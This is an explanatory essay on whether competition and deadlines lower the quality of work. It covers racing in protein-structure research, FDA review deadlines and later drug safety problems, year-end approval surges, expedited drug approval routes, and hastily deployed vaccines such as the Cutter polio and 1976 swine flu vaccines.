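They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from around 6 percent. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth, so the greater difficulty of solving important proteins probably isn't the main explanation. The pattern also held, somewhat more weakly, across projects led by the same scientist, so it doesn't arise just because careless scientists choose fashionable proteins.

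Structures that ended up in a race were almost the same quality as the rest, which fits the theory less well. The difference was 0.018 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Hill and Stein reply that recorded races are a poor measure of what scientists fear, since someone may hurry because of a rival who never appears. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the added competition was associated with about two months less work and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality. This comparison isolates competition only if nothing else about human proteins affects quality. That is hard to prove, although human proteins were slightly less complex than the others on average.

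### Scientists with less reason to race

A better comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and make future work easier. They care less about publishing first, and most of their structures never appear in a journal. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too, so any extra loss of quality in ordinary laboratories is more likely to come from competition.

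| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Share with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Average time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Change in time from low to high potential | about 2½ months less | about 2 months more |
| Change in quality from low to high potential | −0.7 standard deviations | −0.3 standard deviations |

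Structural-genomics groups spent more time on important proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition and estimate its effect at over four months and 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the estimate conservative because structural-genomics groups may also race a little. However, those groups' proteins were simpler on average, and the estimate could be too high if they chose easier proteins among the important ones.

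The groups that raced less also deposited their structures over a year sooner, and their structures of important proteins were of higher quality. Much of the time gap probably arises because ordinary scientists usually wait until they have a draft article before depositing. But anyone who compared only development times would have concluded that slower work was worse. Hill and Stein found harm from cutting projects short for fear of a rival, which need not affect a short project that has no rival.

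### Asking scientists what they would do

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned what each scientist read. They wrote to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete answers. Scientists asked to imagine a project likely to appear in a top journal put the chance of facing a rival team at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent among those asked to imagine one headed for a mid-ranking journal.

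A second question varied the likelihood of a rival. Scientists said they would need 17 months to finish if they read that a rival was very unlikely (less than a 10 percent chance), and 11 months if they read that one was almost certain (more than 90 percent). Those told a rival was almost certain also planned fewer checks, but their overall index was only 3.4 percent lower. For the most demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiments, the difference was 5 to 10 percent.

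The scientists expected to save a third of the time while giving up few of their checks. They may have been reluctant to admit carelessness, and a check done in a hurry may catch less. The extra six months might also have gone mostly to things that add little to quality.

Researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, were asked the same questions. In total, nearly 100,000 invitations produced 8,237 complete answers. Competition shortened the planned time in every field. It reduced the planned checks in ten of eleven groups, and the effect was statistically significant in nine. Random assignment makes this good evidence that competition changes scientists' plans, at least among the minority who answered, but nobody observed what they then did.

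### Repairing the rushed work

Later work closed about three quarters of the gap in quality between the original structures and what Hill and Stein would have expected without racing, judging by the best version of each protein deposited by the end of their data. But improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. On average, the first improvement came after 3.1 years and the best version after 4.1.

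They put the cost of these repeats at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive was founded in 1971. They got this range by multiplying 18,963 to 54,816 repeated structures by $80,000 to $160,000 each. The highest figure includes every repeated structure, even if the new version was no better. Counting only the repeats that improved quality gives $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion. Some of those might have happened without racing, so even this narrower range is rough.

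In *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, Clancy considers the effects real but modest. He points out that racing cut the time on a project only from about 1.9 years to 1.7. He thinks the problem justifies better incentives but doesn't show that science is broken. The loss of quality still matters for some uses, such as designing a drug to fit a protein. That requires a fairly detailed structure, and about 35 percent of structures from ordinary laboratories miss one common threshold for detail.

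A blurry protein structure rarely hurts anyone directly, so we can't use these estimates to predict how many injuries a race between companies would cause. Companies may have less reason to rush than scientists do, because a dangerous product can bring lawsuits, while a poor structure seldom has serious consequences for the scientist. But the archive publishes its quality scores, whereas most buyers can't measure a product's safety before they buy it, so companies can neglect it more easily. Correcting a faulty product also doesn't help the people it has already injured, whereas a better structure can fully replace a poor one, even three years later.

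## Decisions made just before a deadline

Scientists decide when to publish a protein structure, so Hill and Stein had to work hard to rule out other reasons why important structures might be worse. This is easier when someone else sets the deadline. PDUFA gives reviewers six months for priority drugs and ten for standard ones, however difficult the application is, so reviewers who are still undecided in the final weeks have to hurry for reasons unrelated to the drug. Researchers can therefore compare drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times.

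Deadlines remove only part of the confounding, because they don't determine which drugs are still waiting when the deadline is near. Reviewers may approve the straightforward drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until last. The FDA can also meet a deadline by telling the company what is missing instead of approving the drug, and a new review cycle starts when the company responds. Drugs approved long after their first deadline have often been through this process, which may have fixed some of their problems.

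### Approvals before the PDUFA deadlines

The FDA has a strong reason to meet its deadlines. It promised to review nine in ten drugs on time in return for the fees, which pay for many of its staff. Once the FDA misses a drug's deadline, that drug can no longer count towards the goal, so the agency has less reason to hurry. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, led two studies of how this affects approvals.

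The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 and estimated how likely a waiting drug was to win approval in each month of its review. For priority drugs, PDUFA raised this likelihood about eight times as much in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as much as in the eighth. The deadline for standard drugs fell from 12 months to 10 in 1997, and the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

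The effect on safety is more controversial. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with 216 approved at other times. It found that 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs later had a serious safety problem, meaning a safety withdrawal or a new boxed warning, compared with 3 percent of the others.

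The FDA immediately rejected this conclusion. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA also said its own database had different approval times. Three of its staff, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, set out the objections in a letter to the journal, and the agency published its data.

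### What the FDA's corrections changed

The FDA counted 88 drugs approved near their deadlines and 226 others. Five of the near-deadline drugs (5.7 percent) left the market for safety reasons, compared with six of the others (2.7 percent). Ten near-deadline drugs (11.4 percent) and 19 others (8.4 percent) got new boxed warnings. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.19 for withdrawals and p = 0.395 for warnings).

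Carpenter accepted some of the corrections. He admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many more. He released his raw data with a 151-page memo and published new figures, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The last row below combines the FDA's lists of withdrawals and boxed warnings, counting each drug once.

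| Source of the count | Near-deadline drugs | Share with a serious problem | Other drugs | Share with a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, original | 97 | 14% | 216 | 3% |
| Carpenter, revised | 88 | 15% | 226 | 5% |
| FDA's lists, combined | 88 | 15% | 226 | 10% |

The FDA and Carpenter eventually agreed on how many near-deadline drugs had problems, but disagreed about the other drugs. The FDA's lists include 23 other drugs with problems, while Carpenter's figure of 5 percent implies about 11. Chance would rarely produce a difference in problem rates between the two groups as large as the one Carpenter found, but could easily produce one as large as the FDA's.

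The comparison also depends on which warnings count. Seven of the FDA's 19 boxed warnings for other drugs went to antidepressants and antipsychotics, after the agency found risks common to each class. Two of the ten for near-deadline drugs went to the related diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos on the same day. A class-wide warning is weak evidence of how carefully any one drug was reviewed. Without those nine warnings, the rates would be 12.5 percent for near-deadline drugs and 7 percent for the others.

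With so few events, the FDA's p-values can't rule out a real difference. Drugs approved near the deadline were withdrawn at twice the rate of the others, and the five withdrawn included the painkiller Vioxx and the cholesterol drug Baycol. But longer reviews didn't guarantee safety, since four of the six other drugs that were withdrawn had gone through two or three review cycles.

### Later studies of the same deadlines

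In the 2012 study of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the number of drugs already available for it, priority status, year of submission and the company's experience. They found that drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and about 70 percent more safety alerts. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

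They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs the FDA had approved at the same point in the review before PDUFA. This helps address the worry that reviewers leave risky drugs until last, because difficult drugs took longer before 1992 too. The near-deadline drugs still had more problems. But medicine and side-effect monitoring had changed in the meantime, so this comparison is imperfect too.

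In another reply, *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 dataset contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After they corrected the data and added variables, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant.

A larger FDA team then tried to predict safety problems from what reviewers knew before approval. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues, 2017) used an internal database of 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and on sale before the end of 2009. By July 2016, there had been 11 safety withdrawals, and 30 drugs had received new boxed warnings. The size of the clinical trials did not predict these events. Neither did how close to the goal date the FDA approved a drug, according to *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017).

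This is a serious null result, with up to 18 years of follow-up. But the sample excludes drugs submitted during PDUFA's first five years. That removes three of the five near-deadline withdrawals on the FDA's earlier list and three of the six other withdrawals. With only 11 withdrawals, the study could miss a moderate effect.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) supports Carpenter. It covers 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, including biologics (medicines made from living cells), which the FDA team left out. About a third of the drugs had a safety event, so there were many more events to analyse. Drugs approved near a deadline had events at 1.9 times the rate of others (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

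The evidence suggests a real association, probably closer to a doubling than to the sevenfold difference for withdrawals. The FDA's early figures for withdrawals also show a twofold difference. The question is not settled, because researchers with access to the agency's records have twice found no reliable link.

All of these drugs date from 2010 or earlier. According to AgencyIQ's *CDER’s latest novel drug approvals report*, the FDA now allows two months of administrative time on top of the six or ten months for review, which may relieve some of the pressure. The FDA reports that it met or exceeded all ten of its review goals in fiscal 2024, so it still takes the deadlines seriously.

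### The December surge

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) uses approval dates from the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly since 1980. December had 18.6 percent of all approvals, compared with about 8.5 percent if they were spread evenly. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, by 46 percent in the US and 51 percent elsewhere.

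Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving while approvals elsewhere didn't, and Asian approvals rose before the Lunar New Year. Official targets don't explain the pattern. The FDA's fiscal year ends in September, so an annual quota would produce a surge then, and review periods differ between countries.

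They then counted adverse-event reports, in which doctors, patients or companies describe harm that a drug may have caused. The main estimates compare drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Another estimate adjusts for disease and year separately, as well as priority status, the number of prescriptions and the FDA's workload of generic drugs.

| Approved in | Region | Extra reports | Statistically significant at |
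|---|---|---|---|
| December | US | 23% | the 10% level only |
| December | US, with prescriptions and other adjustments | 41% | the 1% level |
| December | EU | 18% | the 1% level |
| Last ten days of a month | US | 24% | the 1% level |
| Last ten days of a month | EU | 8% | the 10% level only |

The 95 percent interval for the first estimate runs from roughly zero to 50 percent. The US difference remained after the adjustment for prescriptions, so greater exposure doesn't seem to explain it.

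Drugs approved in December also had more reports in years when December was busier, with about 10 percent more per drug when the month's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher. This is consistent with reviewers giving each file less attention when they had more to clear.

The results are probably less certain than they look. The analysis counts each combination of drug and disease separately, so a drug that treats ten diseases appears ten times, each time with the same number of reports. The standard errors account for similarities among drugs for the same disease, but not for the same drug appearing repeatedly.

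American regulators have no reason to hurry before the Lunar New Year, so US drugs approved that week should not have more reports than others. Total reports showed no significant increase. But when Cohen and colleagues counted only reports of deaths, those drugs had about 67 percent more than others, a statistically significant difference. This unexpected result suggests that a few unusual drugs can produce a large estimate, which also makes the even larger Thanksgiving estimates hard to trust.

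### Were the December drugs different?

Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that regulators save their most difficult drugs for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more likely than others to be chemically novel, meaning that the molecule was less than 33 percent similar to any earlier candidate, or to be the first to act on a particular biological target. They also hadn't spent an unusual number of days under review, as they would have if regulators had been putting them off.

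These tests make the explanation less likely but don't rule it out. A drug based on an old type of molecule can still have confusing trial results, and neither measure would detect that.

Companies might also time their applications to get a hurried review in December, by submitting standard drugs in February or priority drugs in June. Cohen and colleagues calculated when decisions were due for 1,890 US drugs by adding ten months to the application date for standard drugs and six months for priority drugs. They found no surge of decisions due in December, which is good evidence that companies weren't doing this on a large scale.

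The drugs due in December also had no more adverse-event reports than others. The estimate is about 12 percent fewer, but the interval runs from 41 percent fewer to 31 percent more, so it includes an increase as large as the one for drugs actually approved in December. This result also slightly weakens the case that hurry causes harm, because a drug due in December is presumably more likely than others to get its decision then. If December reviews are worse, some of the extra harm should appear in this group, though the effect may be too diluted to detect.

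### From extra reports to deaths

Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried December approvals cost between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the US and EU. The low figure comes from four numbers. Regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, a drug approved in another month has about 1,200 reports on average, December drugs have about 20 percent more, and 7.6 percent of US reports involve a death:

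77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400

The first three numbers give about 18,500 extra reports, and the last converts them into deaths. The calculation assumes that without the rush, regulators would have approved the same drugs but with more careful instructions on doses and risks, so it counts only the extra reports and not every report about a December drug. The 1,200 reports accumulate over years of sales, so the 1,400 deaths from one December's approvals would also be spread over years.

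A death report means that a patient died and somebody suspected the drug, not that the drug was proven to be the cause. Patients taking a new cancer medicine, for example, often die of cancer. Several people can report the same death, and many deaths that drugs do cause are never reported, so the true number could be higher or lower. Carpenter and colleagues used similar reports to show that withdrawals are associated with real harm, but declined to attribute any number of reports to deadlines.

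The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited because a drug arrived before the new year. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if regulators are normally too cautious, a more lenient review could help the public overall. But they note that this would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not only in December.

### Patent examiners and year-end budgets

Patent examiners face a similar problem. They spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse it is supposed to grant the patent. Each promotion cuts the time allowed by 10 to 15 percent, until the most senior examiners get about half as long as the most junior.

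Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual patent examiners through promotions that reduced the time they had for each application. After a promotion, the same examiner scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Because the study compares each examiner before and after promotion, permanent differences between strict and lenient examiners can't explain the result, although promotion can change more than the time allowed. A bad patent rarely injures anyone, but the study shows more directly than the drug research how less time can lead to more approvals.

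Government budgets create deadlines too, because agencies often lose money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal spending jumps in the last week of the year and that the information technology projects bought then receive lower quality ratings. The agencies may have had plenty of time to assess these projects, but they would have lost the money if they had waited for better ones.

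### Why hurried reviewers approve more

If the harm from drug approvals made just before a deadline is real, the results fit a review that ends before the reviewers are ready, so that they settle open questions too quickly or leave them unsettled. Shorter testing can't be the cause, because companies finish their main clinical trials before they apply, so an FDA deadline doesn't change how many patients took the drug or for how long. A short review alone can't explain the harm either, because a priority drug approved in its sixth month has had more review time than one approved in its fourth.

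A 2003 survey by the US health department's inspector general provides some direct evidence of this. FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a rush to finish drug labels at the end of the process. Doctors rely on the doses and warnings on a label, so a mistake in it can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisers on a smaller share of drugs after it got deadlines. It seemed to consult them least on drugs decided near the deadline, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

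In the 2017 study, by contrast, FDA researchers suggest that reviewers might not have been able to avoid most of the later problems, because none of the pre-approval information they tested predicted them. If so, more time for review would make little difference. But the researchers tested only information that is easy to quantify. A careful reviewer might notice something in 100,000 pages of trial records that doesn't appear in a database of trial sizes and dates.

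Hurried reviewers could meet a deadline by sending a drug back, so the deadline alone doesn't explain why they approve it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that they do so because approvals are visible achievements, which the FDA mentions when it asks Congress for money. Companies and patients complain about a refusal immediately, but the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

Cohen and colleagues propose capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months, or holding drugs approved at the end of the year for a second look in early January. Either change would add little to the average review time. These proposals make sense if the danger comes from finishing too many reviews at once, but would do little good if the FDA needed several more months for every drug.

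## Safety records of drugs and vaccines approved quickly

Adding several months to every drug's review would return the FDA to about its pace in the late 1990s. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) measured the time from first application to approval for the 1,355 new drugs the agency approved from 1980 to 2022. The median was 26.6 months before PDUFA, 12.9 months from then until mid-2012, and 9.9 months from then through 2022. If faster review makes drugs much less safe, a drop that large should have had some visible effect on their safety records.

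But some of the time saved was time that applications had spent waiting in a queue, and shortening that wait doesn't reduce the scrutiny a drug gets. In the late 1980s the agency was short of money and had a backlog of applications, and the fees paid for more reviewers. Approval times also include the months that companies spent answering questions or repairing poor applications. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the fall in approval times between 1991 and 2002 to PDUFA.

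### Less reading or less evidence

Priority review shortens the time the FDA takes to review an application, while accelerated approval reduces the evidence a company needs before it can apply. Of the 1,355 drugs, 695 had priority review and 133 had accelerated approval.

Most drugs with accelerated approval also get priority review. A study that compares all "expedited" drugs with the rest therefore can't show whether any extra harm comes from a shorter review or from less evidence.

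Expedited programmes can also shorten the trials. FDAnews' *Expedited Drug Reviews Raise Safety Concerns, Industry Experts Warn* reports that expedited drugs approved in 2008 spent an average of five years in clinical development, compared with seven and a half for drugs under standard review, and that companies tested them on fewer patients. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000 and 3,000 patients take it in trials, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If only 300 take it, the chance is 26 percent, and a longer FDA review would not raise it.

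### What happened to the drugs afterwards

Studies that followed drugs after approval have produced conflicting results. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) and *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) related the length of each drug's review to the number of serious side effects reported in its first years on sale. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt and colleagues, 2005) and *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after PDUFA. *How safe are new drugs* (Lexchin, 2014) compared successive five-year periods in Canada.

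Two studies from 2017 looked at approval routes. Downing and colleagues' *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* also found more problems among drugs approved near a deadline. FDA staff members Moureaud, Kidd and Jones summarise the results of the other study, by Mostaghim and colleagues, in their literature review, *Expedited approval programs and potential impact on drug postmarketing safety-related actions*.

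| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | 310 US drugs approved 1990–2001, by review time | 12% more serious reactions reported when review was ten months shorter |
| Grabowski and Wang | 293 US drugs approved 1992–2002, by review time | No significant relationship |
| Berndt and colleagues | US drugs before PDUFA and in its first ten years | No significant difference in the share withdrawn for safety |
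| Frank and colleagues | US drugs before and after PDUFA | New boxed warning or withdrawal for 21.2 per 100 drugs before, 26.7 after |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 US drugs approved 2001–2010, by route and review time | 2.2 times the rate of safety events with accelerated approval, but 0.46 times with reviews under 200 days |
| Mostaghim and colleagues | US drugs, expedited and not | 38% more safety changes to labels if expedited, and 48% more changes to boxed warnings and contraindications |
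| Lexchin | 528 Canadian drugs approved 1990–2009, by period | Between 3.9% and 4.4% withdrawn in every period |

### Why the answers differ

The studies of withdrawals had little chance of detecting a moderate difference. Suppose 3 percent of drugs eventually leave the market for safety reasons, and faster review raises this to 4.5 percent. A study would need about 2,500 drugs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, and the FDA approved only 1,355 in 43 years. Detecting a doubling, to 6 percent, would still take about 750 drugs per group. Berndt and colleagues' result makes a very large increase unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

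Lexchin's study has the same weakness, with only five to seven withdrawals in each period. It is also a poor test of speed, because Canadian approval times fell significantly only after 2006, when most of the drugs were already on sale. Canada received 41,923 reports of side effects in 2011, up from 4,663 in 1998, while prescriptions roughly doubled. Lexchin suggests that if regulators got better at spotting harm and still withdrew the same share of drugs, the review before approval may have become less strict. It seems at least as likely that review became stricter, because better detection should have led to more withdrawals unless fewer dangerous drugs were getting through or regulators had become more reluctant to remove them.

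Frank and colleagues had more events to analyze because they counted boxed warnings as well as withdrawals. Their full sample of 748 drugs included 32 that companies withdrew for safety reasons and 114 with boxed warnings, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. But since 2007 the FDA has been able to order safety changes to labels, which it previously had to negotiate with companies. Newer drugs could therefore receive more warnings without being more dangerous. Frank and colleagues say that they could not establish causality.

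Olson's disagreement with Grabowski and Wang is harder to explain, because they used similar drugs, years and adjustments. Olson's drugs had 96,751 reports of serious reactions within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* from AHRQ, a US health research agency that helped pay for the study. Olson included drugs approved in 1990 and 1991, when reviews were very long, so she had a wider range of review times to compare.

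Olson's results and Grabowski and Wang's are closer than they look. In Grabowski and Wang's main analysis, drugs with shorter reviews had slightly more reports, but chance could explain the difference. That analysis used the logarithm of review time, which treats a cut from 40 months to 20 as equal to a cut from 20 to 10. When they used months instead, drugs whose reviews were one year shorter had 1.2 more death reports per year, a statistically significant difference. That is about 10 percent of the average, which was about 12. Olson found 11 percent more death reports for a review ten months shorter. Grabowski and Wang suspect that a few unusual drugs produced their result, and they found no such link for serious reactions in general or for hospital stays.

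They did find a large effect of launching a drug in the US first. Drugs that had already been on sale abroad for a year had about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions a year than drugs new to the world. The average for all drugs was 60. Before PDUFA, the FDA could often learn from the experience of patients in Europe, but faster approval meant that Americans were more often the first to take a drug. Both studies adjust for launch order, so neither counts this as an effect of review speed. Faster review could still harm American patients in this way, although patients in some country have to be the first to take any new drug.

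### Separating the two routes

Much of the remaining conflict disappears when researchers distinguish short reviews from approval based on limited evidence. Three sources besides Downing and colleagues allow this distinction. Moureaud and colleagues describe a study of biologics. Zhu and Liu (2022), in *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, followed 338 drugs approved from 2007 to 2017. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, examined 83 antibody drugs.

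| Source | Priority or short review | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 54% fewer safety events with reviews under 200 days | 120% more safety events |
| Biologics study in Moureaud and colleagues | 89% lower odds of a new warning or withdrawal | Median of 7 label updates, compared with 2 |
| Zhu and Liu | 40% lower risk of a first safety event with priority review alone | 184% higher risk if the drug was also for a rare disease |
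| Hagan and colleagues | No link | Later safety warnings for 63% of drugs, compared with 34% |

These figures don't show that faster review protects patients. Reviewers can finish a clear application sooner than a confusing one, so a short review may be a sign of a good drug. Some of the estimates are very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for the biologics that runs from 8 to 99 percent lower odds. In Zhu and Liu's study, priority review alone was associated with a 37 percent higher risk of a first serious event, such as a boxed warning, but the interval runs from 33 percent lower to 181 percent higher.

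Zhu and Liu also adjusted for review length. Their interval implies that a review ten months shorter was associated with a risk of a serious event between about 17 percent lower and 6 percent higher. This makes a large effect of review time unlikely, at least among drugs in the same number of expedited programmes.

The number of programmes a drug was in mattered much more. Drugs in three or more programmes had about four times the risk of a serious event (95 percent interval 1.7 to 10.2). These drugs typically had a shorter review, along with less evidence at approval or faster development.

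This makes the study by Mostaghim and colleagues hard to interpret. Doshi (2017), in *Speed vs safety in the FDA’s new drug approvals*, asked whether reviewers had rushed and overlooked problems, since most of the expedited drugs had six-month reviews. They may have, but many of those drugs were also in programmes that shorten development or reduce the evidence. Fewer than 5 percent of the changes to boxed warnings described a lower risk, so reductions in risk do not explain most of the extra changes.

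Drugs given accelerated approval may have more safety events partly because they are harsher and their patients are sicker, but some studies compare drugs for similar diseases. In one study of cancer drugs described by Moureaud and colleagues, 7 of 23 drugs with accelerated approval got new warnings within two years, compared with 1 of 32 with regular approval.

Companies also find more problems when they look for them. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up trials included safety analyses, 12 later had a safety action, such as a new warning, compared with 24 of the other 39. But early evidence also seems biased. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*,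 a 2026 comparison of first and updated trial reports, found that early reports tend to understate how much more harmful a new cancer drug is than the treatment it is tested against. If so, a drug will tend to look safer than it is when a company applies for approval sooner.

### Approvals that companies later withdrew

Most drugs withdrawn after accelerated approval are withdrawn because nobody could show that they worked, although people often treat these withdrawals as proof that the route is dangerous. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 33 won regular approval, 8 were still waiting, and 11 had lost the use for which the FDA first approved them. Only one of those 11 was withdrawn for safety reasons. One more drug was withdrawn for safety reasons after it had won regular approval.

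Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, is a clear example of a drug that was approved quickly and probably did not work. The FDA approved it in 2011 because fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. A follow-up trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found that 11.0 percent of those on Makena and 11.5 percent of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. The company resisted withdrawal, and the FDA did not remove the drug until April 2023, so women took it for 12 years, including more than three after the trial had failed.

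Oxbryta, a drug for sickle cell disease, seems to have been harmful. The FDA approved it in November 2019 because it raised patients' haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Later data showed more deaths and more of the painful crises that the disease causes. In one trial of children at risk of stroke, eight died on Oxbryta and two on placebo. Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024, saying that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. The FDA was right that Oxbryta raised haemoglobin. A trial that measured crises and deaths before approval would have taken longer but might have revealed the problem.

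The FDA approved the leukaemia drug Mylotarg in 2000. Grabowski and Wang found that it had one of the highest rates of serious reactions per unit sold in their sample. A follow-up trial found no survival benefit and more deaths from side effects, and Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010. The FDA approved it again in 2017 at a lower dose. More work on the dose before the first approval might have spared some patients harm, but others would have waited longer for a drug that turned out to be useful.

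Other quickly approved drugs helped people sooner. In *Special FDA designations for drug development*, Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature and concluded that drugs on the FDA's special routes offer greater clinical benefit but have more unrecognised side effects. They also found that companies often start the required follow-up trials late or not at all. Quick approval does more damage without timely follow-up, because useless or harmful drugs then stay on sale for longer.

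### Reviews in one or two months

Under the National Priority Voucher program, announced in June 2025, the FDA aims to decide within one or two months of a complete application, much faster than under priority review. Companies submit their manufacturing details and draft label at least 60 days earlier, which gives reviewers somewhat more time. Companies can earn vouchers for aims such as lower prices and American manufacturing, as well as for addressing medical need. The first approval, in December 2025, was for domestic production of a long-established antibiotic.

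By December 2026 the earliest of these products had been on sale for only about a year. In Zhu and Liu's sample, drugs that had a safety event took a median of 1.75 years to reach the first one, and those with a serious event took 2.3 years. A clean record so far would therefore be weak evidence that the programme is safe. The good record of reviews under 200 days is also a poor guide to the programme's safety, since many of those reviews may have been short because the application was clear. A voucher sets the target before reviewers know whether the application is clear, so it is more like the deadlines that Carpenter and colleagues studied.

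### Vaccines made in a hurry

Approving a vaccine too quickly can do more harm than approving most drugs too quickly, because healthy people take vaccines and governments give millions of doses within weeks. Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was tested extensively, in a 1954 trial involving about 1.8 million American children. The government licensed it on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out, after its advisers had met for a few hours. Within two weeks, children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories were developing polio, because Cutter had failed to kill all the virus. About 40,000 children had mild polio, some 200 people were left with paralysis, and ten died.

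The hurry affected manufacturing. During the trial, three separate laboratories tested each batch, but after licensing the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own tests. Cutter had already found live virus in several batches and thrown them away, and the rules didn't require it to tell anyone. A longer trial wouldn't have prevented the disaster, because the children in the trial got vaccine that had been checked more thoroughly.

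In 1976 the US government feared a pandemic after swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Manufacturers had a vaccine ready by October, and about 45 million people took it in ten weeks. Roughly one extra person in 100,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and the government stopped the programme in December. An ordinary trial would have been too small to detect this harm, because it would have needed about 300,000 vaccinated people to have a 95 percent chance of including even one extra case. The pandemic never came, so the harmful decision was to vaccinate before the virus had spread. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, had suggested stockpiling the doses and waiting.

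The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic code to authorisation in the US. Researchers had already spent years on the underlying technology. Companies overlapped their trial phases, and governments paid them to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a trial had failed, the companies would have had to throw doses away, so the overlap put money at risk but didn't commit anyone to releasing the vaccine. Overlap is more dangerous in a shipyard, where builders may have to live with an early mistake.

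Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine in a full-sized trial of about 44,000 participants, and Moderna tested its vaccine in one of about 30,000. Infection rates were high, so enough volunteers caught the virus to give a quick result. But for emergency use the FDA accepted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, less than it wanted for a full licence, and it decided on Pfizer's application in three weeks.

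| Vaccine | Harm | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | Paralysis, including in people whom vaccinated children infected | 1 per 1,000 children vaccinated |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Guillain-Barré syndrome | 1 extra case per 100,000 people |
| Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine | Heart inflammation in boys aged 16 and 17 | 1 per 9,500 second doses |
| Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine | Blood clots with low platelets | 4 per million doses |

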